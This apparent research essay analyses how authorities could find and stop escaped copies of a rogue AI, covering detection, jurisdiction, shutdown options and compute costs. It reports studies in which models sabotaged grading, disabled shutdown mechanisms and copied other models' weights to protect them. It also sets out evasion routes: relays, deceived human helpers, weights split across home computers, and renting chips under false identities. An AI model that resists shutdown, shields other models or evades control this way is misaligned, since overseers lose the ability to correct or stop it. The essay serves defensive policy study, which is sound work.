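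Catching one copy should also make the others easier to find. Identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, and examining the first one may reveal the accounts, tools and hiding places the rest use. That raises the chance of catching them all above p^n. The remaining copies might change their methods once they noticed that one had been caught, which would lower the chance again.

Investigators can sometimes miss a few copies of an AI without disaster. If they catch 45 out of 50, they have removed 90% of the workforce, which would be an excellent result against a fraud gang. The remaining five matter much more if they can replace the 45 that were caught.

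### When a population of copies shrinks

If each copy starts an average of b new copies a day and defenders remove a share d of existing copies each day, the population changes by a daily factor of 1 + b − d. It shrinks only if defenders remove copies faster than new ones start (d > b).

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each of which starts one new copy every ten days, so b is 0.10. If defenders remove 8% a day, the population grows by 2% a day and reaches about 5,900 after three months. If they remove 12% a day, it falls to about 160 in the same time, but removing the last copy takes most of a year.

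The effect of a single large raid can wear off quickly. If defenders removed 900 of the 1,000 copies in one day and then stopped, they would face 1,000 again within four weeks. *Personality Self-Replicators* noted that Emotet, a family of malicious software, was spreading again within a year of a 2021 operation in which law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, so its return doesn't show that software can recover by itself.

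Growth at a constant rate can't go on for long, because each new copy needs somewhere to run. At 2.2 hours per terabyte, a copy could send out its weights about ten times a day, so the connection is unlikely to be the limit. Suitable hardware, and the money or stolen accounts to get it, would run out much sooner. Defenders can therefore win by lowering b as well as by raising d, for example by repairing the flaw that lets copies onto new servers or by checking who is renting large amounts of compute. For rented copies, the model's owner can do both at once by refusing requests from old and new copies.

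### How fast a copy works

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page showed the Anthropic model producing 62.2 tokens per second, or around 2,800 words per minute at about three quarters of a word per token. *Counting AGIs* (2024) gave average human speeds of 52 words per minute for typing and 238 for reading. The model therefore writes about 54 times as fast as a person types and 12 times as fast as a person reads. If people think at 380 words per minute, it writes about 7 times as fast as a person thinks. Some models can run faster at a higher price. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed of 52.8 tokens per second.

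Amodei's range for powerful AI, 10 to 100 times human speed, is similar to the figures from the comparisons with reading and typing. In an earlier essay, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, he reasoned that a model could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He added that larger models are slower and newer chips faster, and that these effects had roughly cancelled out.

An AI that produces words quickly does not always finish work quickly. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 62.2 tokens per second, generating that many tokens takes between 27 minutes and four and a half hours, so on those tasks a copy would have been somewhere between twice as fast as a person and more than four times slower. Later models may use fewer tokens, and every copy can work through the night, but the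 figure of 30 times human speed assumes efficient future systems and does not describe how agents performed in 2025.

### How much a copy can do before anyone responds

At 30 times human speed, a copy that runs for 24 hours before anyone stops it does 720 hours of work. A person working 40 hours a week would need 18 weeks to do the same. The table gives the equivalent working time for other delays and speeds, assuming 46 working weeks a year.

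| Delay before the copy stops | At 10 times human speed | At 30 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 24 hours | 6 weeks | 18 weeks | 1.3 years |
| 10 days | 1.3 years | 4 years | 13 years |
| 10 months | 40 years | 120 years | 400 years |

The delays are realistic for legal action. A judge can approve an urgent search warrant within hours, but it is valid only in that judge's country. A 2023 European Union regulation lets authorities in one member state order a company in another to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Elsewhere, police often have to ask the other government for help. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. All these times are for obtaining evidence, and getting someone to switch off a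 foreign server can take another request.

Law enforcement can work at this pace against people because a human suspect also needs months to plan something ambitious. In ten months, a fraudster can defraud many more people but can't do a lifetime's work.

These figures overstate what a copy could achieve, because much of what it depends on would still run at its usual speed. Suppose a fraud takes a person 40 hours, 30 thinking and writing and 10 waiting for victims to reply and payments to clear. At 30 times human speed, the thinking and writing take one hour, but the waiting still takes 10. The copy therefore needs 11 hours, which makes it only 3.6 times as fast as the person, and no increase in its speed could get the total below 10 hours. Amodei qualified his estimate in the same way, noting that the physical world or other software may slow a fast AI down. However, a copy can run other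 frauds while it waits, and breaking into computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, involves much less waiting for people.

Defenders can use fast copies too. A large provider has far more hardware than an intruder is likely to steal, and it can have AI systems read its activity logs continuously. It normally needs no warrant to suspend a customer who breaks its terms. Deciding to act is often the slow part, because cutting off the wrong customer could shut down a hospital's records or an online shop. Companies can shorten that delay by deciding in advance when software may suspend an account without human approval, but they cannot do this on someone else's server. If an AI monitor spots a rogue copy within a minute, but the copy is running on a server abroad whose owner won't cooperate, investigators may still have to wait months for a foreign court.

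## Whether many copies act as one group

A thousand copies of an AI working towards the same goal would be much harder to contain than a thousand that get in each other's way. If the copies were perfectly united, they would be like one person with a thousand bodies, and investigators would have no disagreements to exploit. Less united copies would be more like a gang or a company. If they only spread and repeated the same behaviour, they would be most like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

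### Informants and plea bargains

Police often break up a gang by catching one member and offering a lighter sentence in return for help against the rest. In June 2011, FBI agents arrested Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec. He was looking after two young cousins and faced more than twenty years in prison, and he agreed to cooperate almost at once. He stayed online under his usual name while agents watched, and helped them identify at least eight other hackers. A judge later sentenced him to the seven months he had already served.

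The method works because a gang member's interests can differ from the gang's. Rivalry also helps the police, since a gang that fights over territory makes enemies who are glad to inform on it.

A copy of an AI might have no private interest of this kind. If it doesn't object to being deleted, a prosecutor has little to offer it. Investigators can still learn about the other copies by examining one they have seized, but its files contain nothing from after the seizure, whereas Monsegur kept collecting evidence for months after his arrest.

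### The case for loyal copies

Copies could be far more loyal to each other than the members of any gang. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that economic competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work.

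The argument starts from the fact that people work far better when they are rested and focused. The owner of an emulation could save it in that state, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist this. Groups that accepted deletion would get more work out of the same hardware, so they could charge less and drive the others out of the market.

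Saved states would also solve the problem of trust, because a group could test one saved copy exhaustively for loyalty, and every copy made from it would start with the same motives. Shulman accepted that copies might drift apart as they had different experiences, but he answered that the group could delete each one after a limited time and start again from the saved state. He also imagined a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy along with 90% of the attacker's own population. People would regard those losses as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace them and would treat them much like its everyday deletions.

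Shulman extended the argument to AI in a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Today's models meet some of his conditions, since every copy of a model starts from the same weights and most copies stop when their task ends. But he was predicting the result of long competition between groups of copies, whereas developers mostly train models to be useful to customers, not to be loyal to other copies. An emulation would also inherit a person's aims, while it isn't clear how far a language model has stable aims that carry over between tasks.

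### Models that protected other models

In some experiments, AI models have protected each other without being told to. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models routine work, such as grading another model's output or clearing files off an old server. Doing the work properly would cause the other model to be shut down or deleted. All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other model, for example by making deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. The rate of protection reached 99% in some conditions.

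*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights elsewhere in up to 97% of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous because the people in charge know the shutdown has not happened.

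A replication suggests that the models in these tests were favouring a colleague, whether human or AI, rather than showing the loyalty to AI over people that would make informants rare. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the tests on five of the models and confirmed that they protected other models, especially those with which they had a good working record. It then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, the rates of protection for humans and AIs did not differ significantly.

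Nobody yet knows why the models do this. Kahn noted that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the task, whereas these prompts contained no such language. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of a research centre involved in the study, the researchers stressed that "peer-preservation" is only a label for the behaviour and does not imply genuine intent. The cause matters less for containment when one AI monitors another, because a monitor that inflates marks for whatever it works with is unreliable, even if it would do the same for a person.

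### Same model, different aims

A copy's aims come partly from its weights, which all copies share, and partly from its instructions and memory, which can differ. If training gave a model a lasting aim, such as keeping its weights from deletion, every copy would start with that aim. But if one copy became misaligned because of something in its own memory, the others would have no particular reason to help it and might report it.

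Copies with identical instructions can still end up in conflict. If two copies each aim to make "my task" succeed and only one of the tasks can, their aims are worded the same but require different results. An aim such as "this model should keep running" avoids this conflict because any copy can advance it for all the others.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites this work as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can readily end up in a turf war.

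Their own study tested milder conflicts, using 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served everyone, and in others each person had their own agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value that the agents achieved. The last row shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they had displaced.

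| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Many agents did nothing. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 agents never did.

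The agents in these teams served different people and had no common goal. The results show that running on the same model is not enough to make agents cooperate, but they leave open how well copies would work together if they shared an aim. It would also be unwise to count on copies staying this disorganised, because fairly simple changes helped. In the computing-budget scenarios, adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size. In the clinic, a few extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95%, well above that of the single agent. Epoch AI also argued in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that today's reliance on elaborate prompts to organise teams of agents is unlikely to last.

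### Managers and staff

A company's employees officially share an aim, but they also have their own careers and consciences, so some may report a crime or refuse to take part in it. Theranos, which sold unreliable blood tests, collapsed after two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, took their concerns to regulators and the press.

Teams of AI agents may provide less of this check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

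The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It was 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Because of these gaps, a test of one copy is a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave. The most reliable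 remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

None of these agents had a harmful aim, and most of them did only the part of the job that the manager gave them. This makes it less likely that copies would restrain each other as employees do. A misaligned manager might not need workers who share its aim, as long as they keep to their own tasks. OpenAI's agents shared a message board when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reported no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

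Regulators can also contain a company from outside by giving orders to its owners or directors. This method also works for AI copies as long as one organisation runs them all. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that such an organisation can control the whole system by itself. It can no longer do so once its agents deal with other organisations' agents, and the open internet has no central authority. A rogue deployment would have no director whom a regulator could order to stop it.

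### What happened to Conficker

Engineers fight a computer worm by patching the flaw that lets it in and by seizing the servers or web addresses its makers use to send it instructions. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. A coalition of companies and researchers then took control of the web addresses that the worm checked for instructions, and its makers eventually abandoned it.

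The takeover kept the makers from using the infected machines, but removing the worm took far longer. In early 2011 it was still on more than five million computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million still infected six years after the takeover. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, so it took about a year and a half to halve. National clean-up campaigns made no measurable difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm its makers could no longer use was not worth the effort of removing, but neglected machines attract other attackers. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the machines with the worm also carried GameOver Zeus, the banking malware linked to Bogachev.

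Cutting off the source of orders would achieve less against copies of an AI than against a worm like Conficker. A computer infected with Conficker did little without orders, but an AI agent can work out its own next step. It can also switch methods when one stops working, which a worm can't do unless its makers update it.

However, copies of an AI could not persist as easily as Conficker did. The worm survived on ordinary computers whose owners barely noticed it, whereas a large model needs expensive chips and a rented copy needs paid access. This barrier will weaken if developers fit dangerous abilities into models small enough to run on a home computer.

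### One weakness in every copy

Copies of an AI share flaws as well as strengths. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because they all ran the same software. Investigators can practise tricks on their own copy of an AI model, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others. Defenders who use the same model as a monitor have to expect it to fall for the same tricks.

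In August 2023, somebody who held the right digital key sent out an update that switched off most of Mozi, a network of infected household devices, but a significant part of the network was still active nearly two years later.

Shared habits can also help investigators find copies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists several that might reveal AI agents, including the web domains and cloud companies they tend to choose, and rates the value of such fingerprints as medium. But a popular model has a huge number of lawful copies with the same habits, so to avoid flagging all of them, investigators would need something specific to the rogue copies, such as a phrase from their shared instructions.

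Copies may make the same choices without planning to. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model all received the same forecast about other drivers and kept avoiding the emptier road, which people took. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also found that giving every agent the same information kept their choices aligned, which left the group worse off. Rogue copies that picked their hiding places separately might crowd into the same few, where one search would find many of them. But the same tendency could help copies that had lost contact find each other, since each could predict where the others would go.

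A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy on its own machines, but it cannot change weights that someone has already taken. Patching the software that the copies attack works against all of them, wherever they run, but as with the Conficker worm, the patch protects only the computers whose owners install it.

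## An offender with no body and no single location

Anyone who wants to stop a copy on somebody else's machine has to find the machine first. Every running copy has a location, because its weights sit in the memory of particular chips in a particular building, and those chips draw power. It is largely true that an AI has no body to seize, since software can do most of its work without a robot, but people often make the search sound hopeless by confusing this with having no location.

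A single copy of an AI can be in more than one place at once. A large model runs across several chips. A rented copy and its model may also be in different countries, in which case investigators could stop it in either place.

Weights that nobody is running are harder to find because a stored file uses no electricity. By Nesov's estimates, even the largest models of 2026 would fit on one ordinary hard drive. But the file can't do anything until somebody loads it onto suitable chips.

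### What a copy avoids by having no body

Police can physically detain a human suspect, but with an AI they can seize only the hardware. A copy of the AI also has no face for witnesses to recognise, leaves no fingerprints, and never has to show a passport at a border.

An AI copy cannot be injured, and it is far from the scene of its crime. A guard may shoot a bank robber and a bomb may kill its maker, but an AI that fails to break into a bank's computers loses a stolen password or, at worst, one copy of itself.

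Police can starve out a gunman in a house, but a person can go weeks without food. A computer stops almost immediately if it loses both mains and backup power, but it can restart undamaged when the power comes back, provided the weights are still on its drive.

### What it loses by having no hands

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Some of these would be enough on their own for the AI to survive in one region. People now build and maintain nearly all of this infrastructure.

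The hardware needs frequent attention. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a 72-chip rack would be interrupted about once a month. A restart clears many faults, but others require someone to replace a broken part by hand.

Technicians replace a data centre's broken parts without knowing what runs on them, so an AI hidden among the ordinary customers would have its hardware maintained for it. Its lack of hands would therefore do little to stop it from committing fraud for a few months. This lack would be a far greater obstacle to an AI that tried to do without people altogether, or whose attacks shut down the power stations and chip factories it relied on.

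### Hired, deceived and sympathetic helpers

An AI can try to get people to do its physical work, and human criminals already hire such help remotely. Christina Chapman kept dozens of company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean IT workers abroad could log in through them and appear to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. FBI agents searched her home in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

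Some helpers don't know what they are helping with. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were filming a prank. Police arrested them within days, but several of the North Korean suspects had flown out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. An AI could similarly divide a job into harmless-looking errands, such as collecting a parcel or plugging in a server.

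Others might help out of sympathy. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users said they had lost a friend. Hiding a server from the police is a much bigger step than complaining about a product, but an AI that talks to millions of people would need only a few who were willing to do it.

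Relying on human helpers brings back some of the weaknesses an AI avoids by having no body, because helpers have addresses, can be arrested and may talk. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems, which might at least alert those who have been deceived. Helpers also suit some jobs much better than others. A stranger hired online can install a server, but making advanced chips takes specialised factories and thousands of skilled staff.

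### How to find a running copy

Investigators would usually start with an internet address. The hosting company or internet provider that controls the address can often identify which customer or machine was using it at a given time. If the copy sends its traffic through a relay, the address leads only to the relay, and investigators need another set of records. If there were three relays in three countries and each legal request took ten months, the search would take two and a half years, and many of the records would probably be gone by then.

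Other kinds of evidence can narrow the search:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting records | Which customer rented a machine | Hosting companies | The customer's name may be false |
| Network traffic | Which machines contact a model provider | Internet and model providers | Lawful agents produce the same traffic |
| Power use | Where there is unexplained computing | Building owners, electricity companies | A small cluster looks like any other business |
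| Payment trails | Who pays for a server or model | Banks, payment firms | The sums can be small |
| Public traces | What a copy has posted, or whom it has bothered | Anyone | They rarely show where it runs |

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control, and their strongest lead was network traffic. One expert said a highly capable model needs at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and 72 or more for some designs. Few companies run such models, so an agent on an ordinary computer has to connect to one of them to do its reasoning. The expert called watching for this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

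That advice dates from June 2026, before the release of Kimi K3's weights increased the number of places where a capable model can run. Monitoring traffic to model providers also fails when a copy runs from its own weights, because it does not need to contact a provider. Even when a copy does contact one, so many legitimate programs do the same that only an unusual amount or timing of traffic would stand out. A security engineer told the researchers that years of trying to flag abnormal computer activity automatically had "never really succeeded".

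How much investigators can see depends heavily on where the agent runs. If a company runs it in the cloud, the model provider may have detailed logs, although some business customers can switch logging off. If both the agent and the model run on someone's own computer, outsiders see almost nothing, and the agent's browsing looks like the owner's. Several of the experts were not very worried about this case because the models that fit on home computers were still weak.

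Power use is most helpful for finding large clusters. A rack that draws 140 kilowatts uses as much electricity as more than a hundred American homes, which would be conspicuous in a rented garage but not in a data centre. Payments may reveal even less. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day for about $75, which is unlikely to raise suspicion.

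Public evidence is easier to collect. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour in more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users shared online. Investigators can use these transcripts to spot a model that is behaving badly, but most come from ordinary chatbot sessions and don't point to a hidden server.

Authorities could also track the chips. Barnett and colleagues considered it technically feasible to track shipments and inspect data centres, but in July 2025 they judged that secure location tracking built into chips didn't yet have even working prototypes. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip can delay its reply to seem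 further away, but it can't speed up the signal to seem closer. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates location this way. Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is running.

### When the machines are in several countries

Suppose investigators trace a copy to a server in Brazil. A German company runs the server, and the copy rents its model from an American provider. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains two grounds on which governments can claim authority. Under the territorial principle, Brazil can claim authority over a machine on its soil. Under the nationality principle, Germany can claim authority over its own company's operations abroad, which makes the company a legal "hook" into a foreign data centre. The American government can pressure the model provider.

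In this example, involving more countries makes the copy easier to stop, because any one of the three governments might be able to do it. If there were instead three complete copies in three countries, each on a local company's hardware, all three governments would have to act, and a single refusal would leave a copy running.

The review also warns that a state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without gaining control of it. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought it for more than four years, until Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring American companies to hand over data they control wherever they store it. Microsoft was a law-abiding company with its headquarters in the United States, and prosecutors would have had much less leverage over a foreign company with no American business.

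A government that receives a request to shut down servers will also want to know who is behind the attack. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Without good evidence, a foreign government might reasonably suspect that the claim of a rogue AI was an excuse for espionage.

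### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If a rogue AI had already spread across the world, investigators might not have time to track down each machine. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States might carry out quickly and alone. The paper assumes an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and can keep running without humans to maintain it. That AI is far more dangerous than the one in the parity argument, so the options are more drastic too.

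A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. Vermeer estimated that each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Buildings provide some protection, and metal walls without windows cut the field to about a tenth. The pulse might therefore wreck the public's electricity supply while sparing many data centres. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concluded that this approach may not be viable.

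**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considered three ways to do this:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic should take. That would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
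- Crews could disconnect the main internet exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considered it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

Any of these measures would do enormous damage to finance, public safety and other services. They would only slow the AI's spread and coordination, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. A copy that rented access to a remote model would stop once it lost the connection, but a copy with its own weights and chips could keep running offline.

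A rogue AI might also be fought with other software. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might need as much independence as its target, and people could then lose control of it too. But its makers could give it whole data centres, a major advantage over a rogue AI that had to find hardware wherever it could. Vermeer thought software was more likely to work than the other options but still highly speculative.

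Catching one person is far less disruptive than shutting down the global internet. Even an exceptionally disruptive manhunt, the search for the surviving Boston Marathon bomber in April 2013, kept about a million people indoors for less than a day and ended in his capture. A global internet shutdown would disrupt billions of lives, and people would still have to deal with the AI.

These drawbacks come from not knowing where the copies are. Vermeer noted that if the authorities could identify specific targets, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

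### "Just unplug it"

How much we can rely on unplugging a rogue AI depends on who owns the machines it runs on.

**One data centre with a willing owner.** If every copy runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer can end the programs, cancel their passwords and disconnect the building from the internet. OpenAI was able to shut down its own agents in July 2026 because it was running them. Cutting the mains supply is not enough, since data centres have backup batteries and generators, but staff can turn those off too.

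Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that switching off a model on known machines is often practical and effective. They add that somebody has to notice the danger in time, trace it to machines within reach, and stop it without creating a worse hazard. The last condition could be difficult to meet if hospitals or banks rely on the same model and have no substitute. If the developer knows a rogue deployment is running somewhere in the building but can't find it, the developer can still shut everything down. That would be expensive, but one company could decide to do it. The shutdown wouldn't undo anything the copies had already done elsewhere, such as installing malware on other computers.

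**Rented machines in several countries.** Most hosting companies would be willing to help if shown convincing evidence, so the hard part is reaching all of them at about the same time. Police showed they can do this in May 2024, when Operation Endgame took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries that criminals were using to spread malicious software. A year later police had to seize about 300 more, partly because new versions and successor groups had appeared. Shutting down rented machines is therefore realistic, but it takes months of preparation and may need repeating.

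**Machines whose owners don't know or don't want to stop.** Owners who don't know are sometimes easier to deal with, because authorities may be able to remove the software without their help. In January 2025 the American government announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from about 4,200 computers in the United States this way. Investigators had gained access to a server that controlled the infected computers, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. A copy of an AI might have no such server or command. Barnett and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers.

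Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. The program restarts the model when the authorities appear to have relaxed their emergency measures. If this worked, an apparently successful shutdown could fail months later.

But such an AI would be extremely slow. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about 100 home computers with 16 gigabytes of spare memory each. Every token would have to pass through all of them in turn, which would take three seconds at 30 milliseconds per step. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take 50 minutes, compared with about 17 seconds at 60 tokens per second. The AI would also fail whenever somebody switched off one of the computers, unless another held the same part of the weights. The danger is much greater with models small enough to fit on a single machine.

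Some owners might knowingly keep running the AI, either as criminals who profit from it or because they believe it deserves protection. They have bodies and addresses, so police in their own country can search the building, take the hardware and arrest them. If their government protects them, as Russia protects Bogachev, other countries can block the machine's known connections but have no lawful way to switch it off.

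## Access to computers, money and identity

An escaped AI needs advanced chips to keep running, whereas a human fugitive needs food and shelter, which are cheap and sold everywhere. Unless the AI steals the chips, it has to pay for them, and it may have to convince the seller that it is a genuine customer. Investigators who can't find a copy of the AI may therefore still be able to cut off its access to chips.

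### What it costs to stay running

Most customers rent AI chips by the hour. A common unit is a server with eight H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, such a server costs about $140,000 to $280,000 a year (8 chips × 8,760 hours). Prices in mid-October 2026 were within that range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a price of $2.74 for transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates, or about $192,000 and $247,000 a year for the server.

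The largest models need much more hardware. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 640 gigabytes, well short of the 1.56 terabytes that Kimi K3's weights take up. By Nesov's estimates, one of the largest models of 2026 would fit in a rack of 72 newer chips. Sources differ widely on what those chips cost to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median posted price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation in November 2026. Later that month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put one of those chips, Nvidia's B200, at $9.52 an hour.

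The smallest model in the table is Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on one older chip. The chip's price is Sarı's median for chips released between 2020 and 2023.

| Model | Chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 older chip | $1.60 | $14,000 |
| A model of up to about 600 gigabytes | 8 H100s | $2.74 | $192,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 H100s | $2.74 | $576,000 |
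| One of the largest models of 2026 | 72 of the newest chips | $5.45 to $9.52 | $3.4 million to $6 million |

At the earlier estimate of 200 to 1,400 copies per rack, each copy would cost between $2,500 and $30,000 a year, well below an average American salary even at the high end. But an escaped AI can't start with a single copy's share of the rack, because it needs enough chips to hold the whole model before it can run at all. A rented copy avoids this problem by paying another company for each token, which costs about $75 a day, or $27,000 a year, for a very active agent.

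### Whether it could earn enough

The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024. One such salary would not pay for an eight-chip server, but the server could run many copies of an AI, each with its own job. In 2022 the American government warned that some North Korean IT workers, who used false identities to get remote work, were earning more than $300,000 a year each.

Honest work would probably pay an AI much less than it pays a person. If an escaped model can do a job, customers can usually buy the same work from its developer, or from the provider of a similar model, for little more than the cost of running the model. The escaped copy would have to match that price while paying to stay hidden. To earn a human salary, it would have to pass as a human, which means getting through an employer's checks and having a bank account for the wages.

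Fraud has higher margins. The internet crimes reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims an average of about $20,000 per complaint, so the losses from ten average complaints would rent an eight-chip server for a year. A few very large losses pull that average up, and banks freeze some of the money before criminals can spend it. But the most successful human hackers take far more than an AI would need. Victims lost $100 million or more to Bogachev's GameOver Zeus network, enough to rent over 500 such servers for a year.

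A copy with human-level skill at fraud could therefore probably afford the computing it needs to run. It would still have to convert the proceeds into a form of payment that a computing company accepts.

### Who rents out chips and what they ask

In an *identity check*, also called know-your-customer, a seller verifies who a customer is. Computing companies differ greatly in how much checking they do.

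Large cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google normally ask for a payment card or bank details, and often a working phone number. New customers can usually rent few advanced chips or none, and have to apply for more. Renting servers from these firms is also expensive. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) listed Amazon's price for a prepaid eight-chip server at $47.76 an hour, or about $418,000 a year.

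A patient person can get past these safeguards. In 2021 Charles Parks of Nebraska opened accounts with two large cloud providers under various names and invented companies. He talked the providers into giving him more computing power and letting him pay later, then used $3.5 million worth of computing, which he never paid for, to mine about $1 million in cryptocurrency. In 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He needed only plausible emails and paperwork to get the servers, and a human-level AI could produce those.

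Dozens of smaller companies rent out chips too, and Sarı tracks prices at 75 providers. Some want a signed contract and a large deposit, while others ask for little more than an email address and a payment card. Customers have rented several eight-chip servers at once without any identity check.

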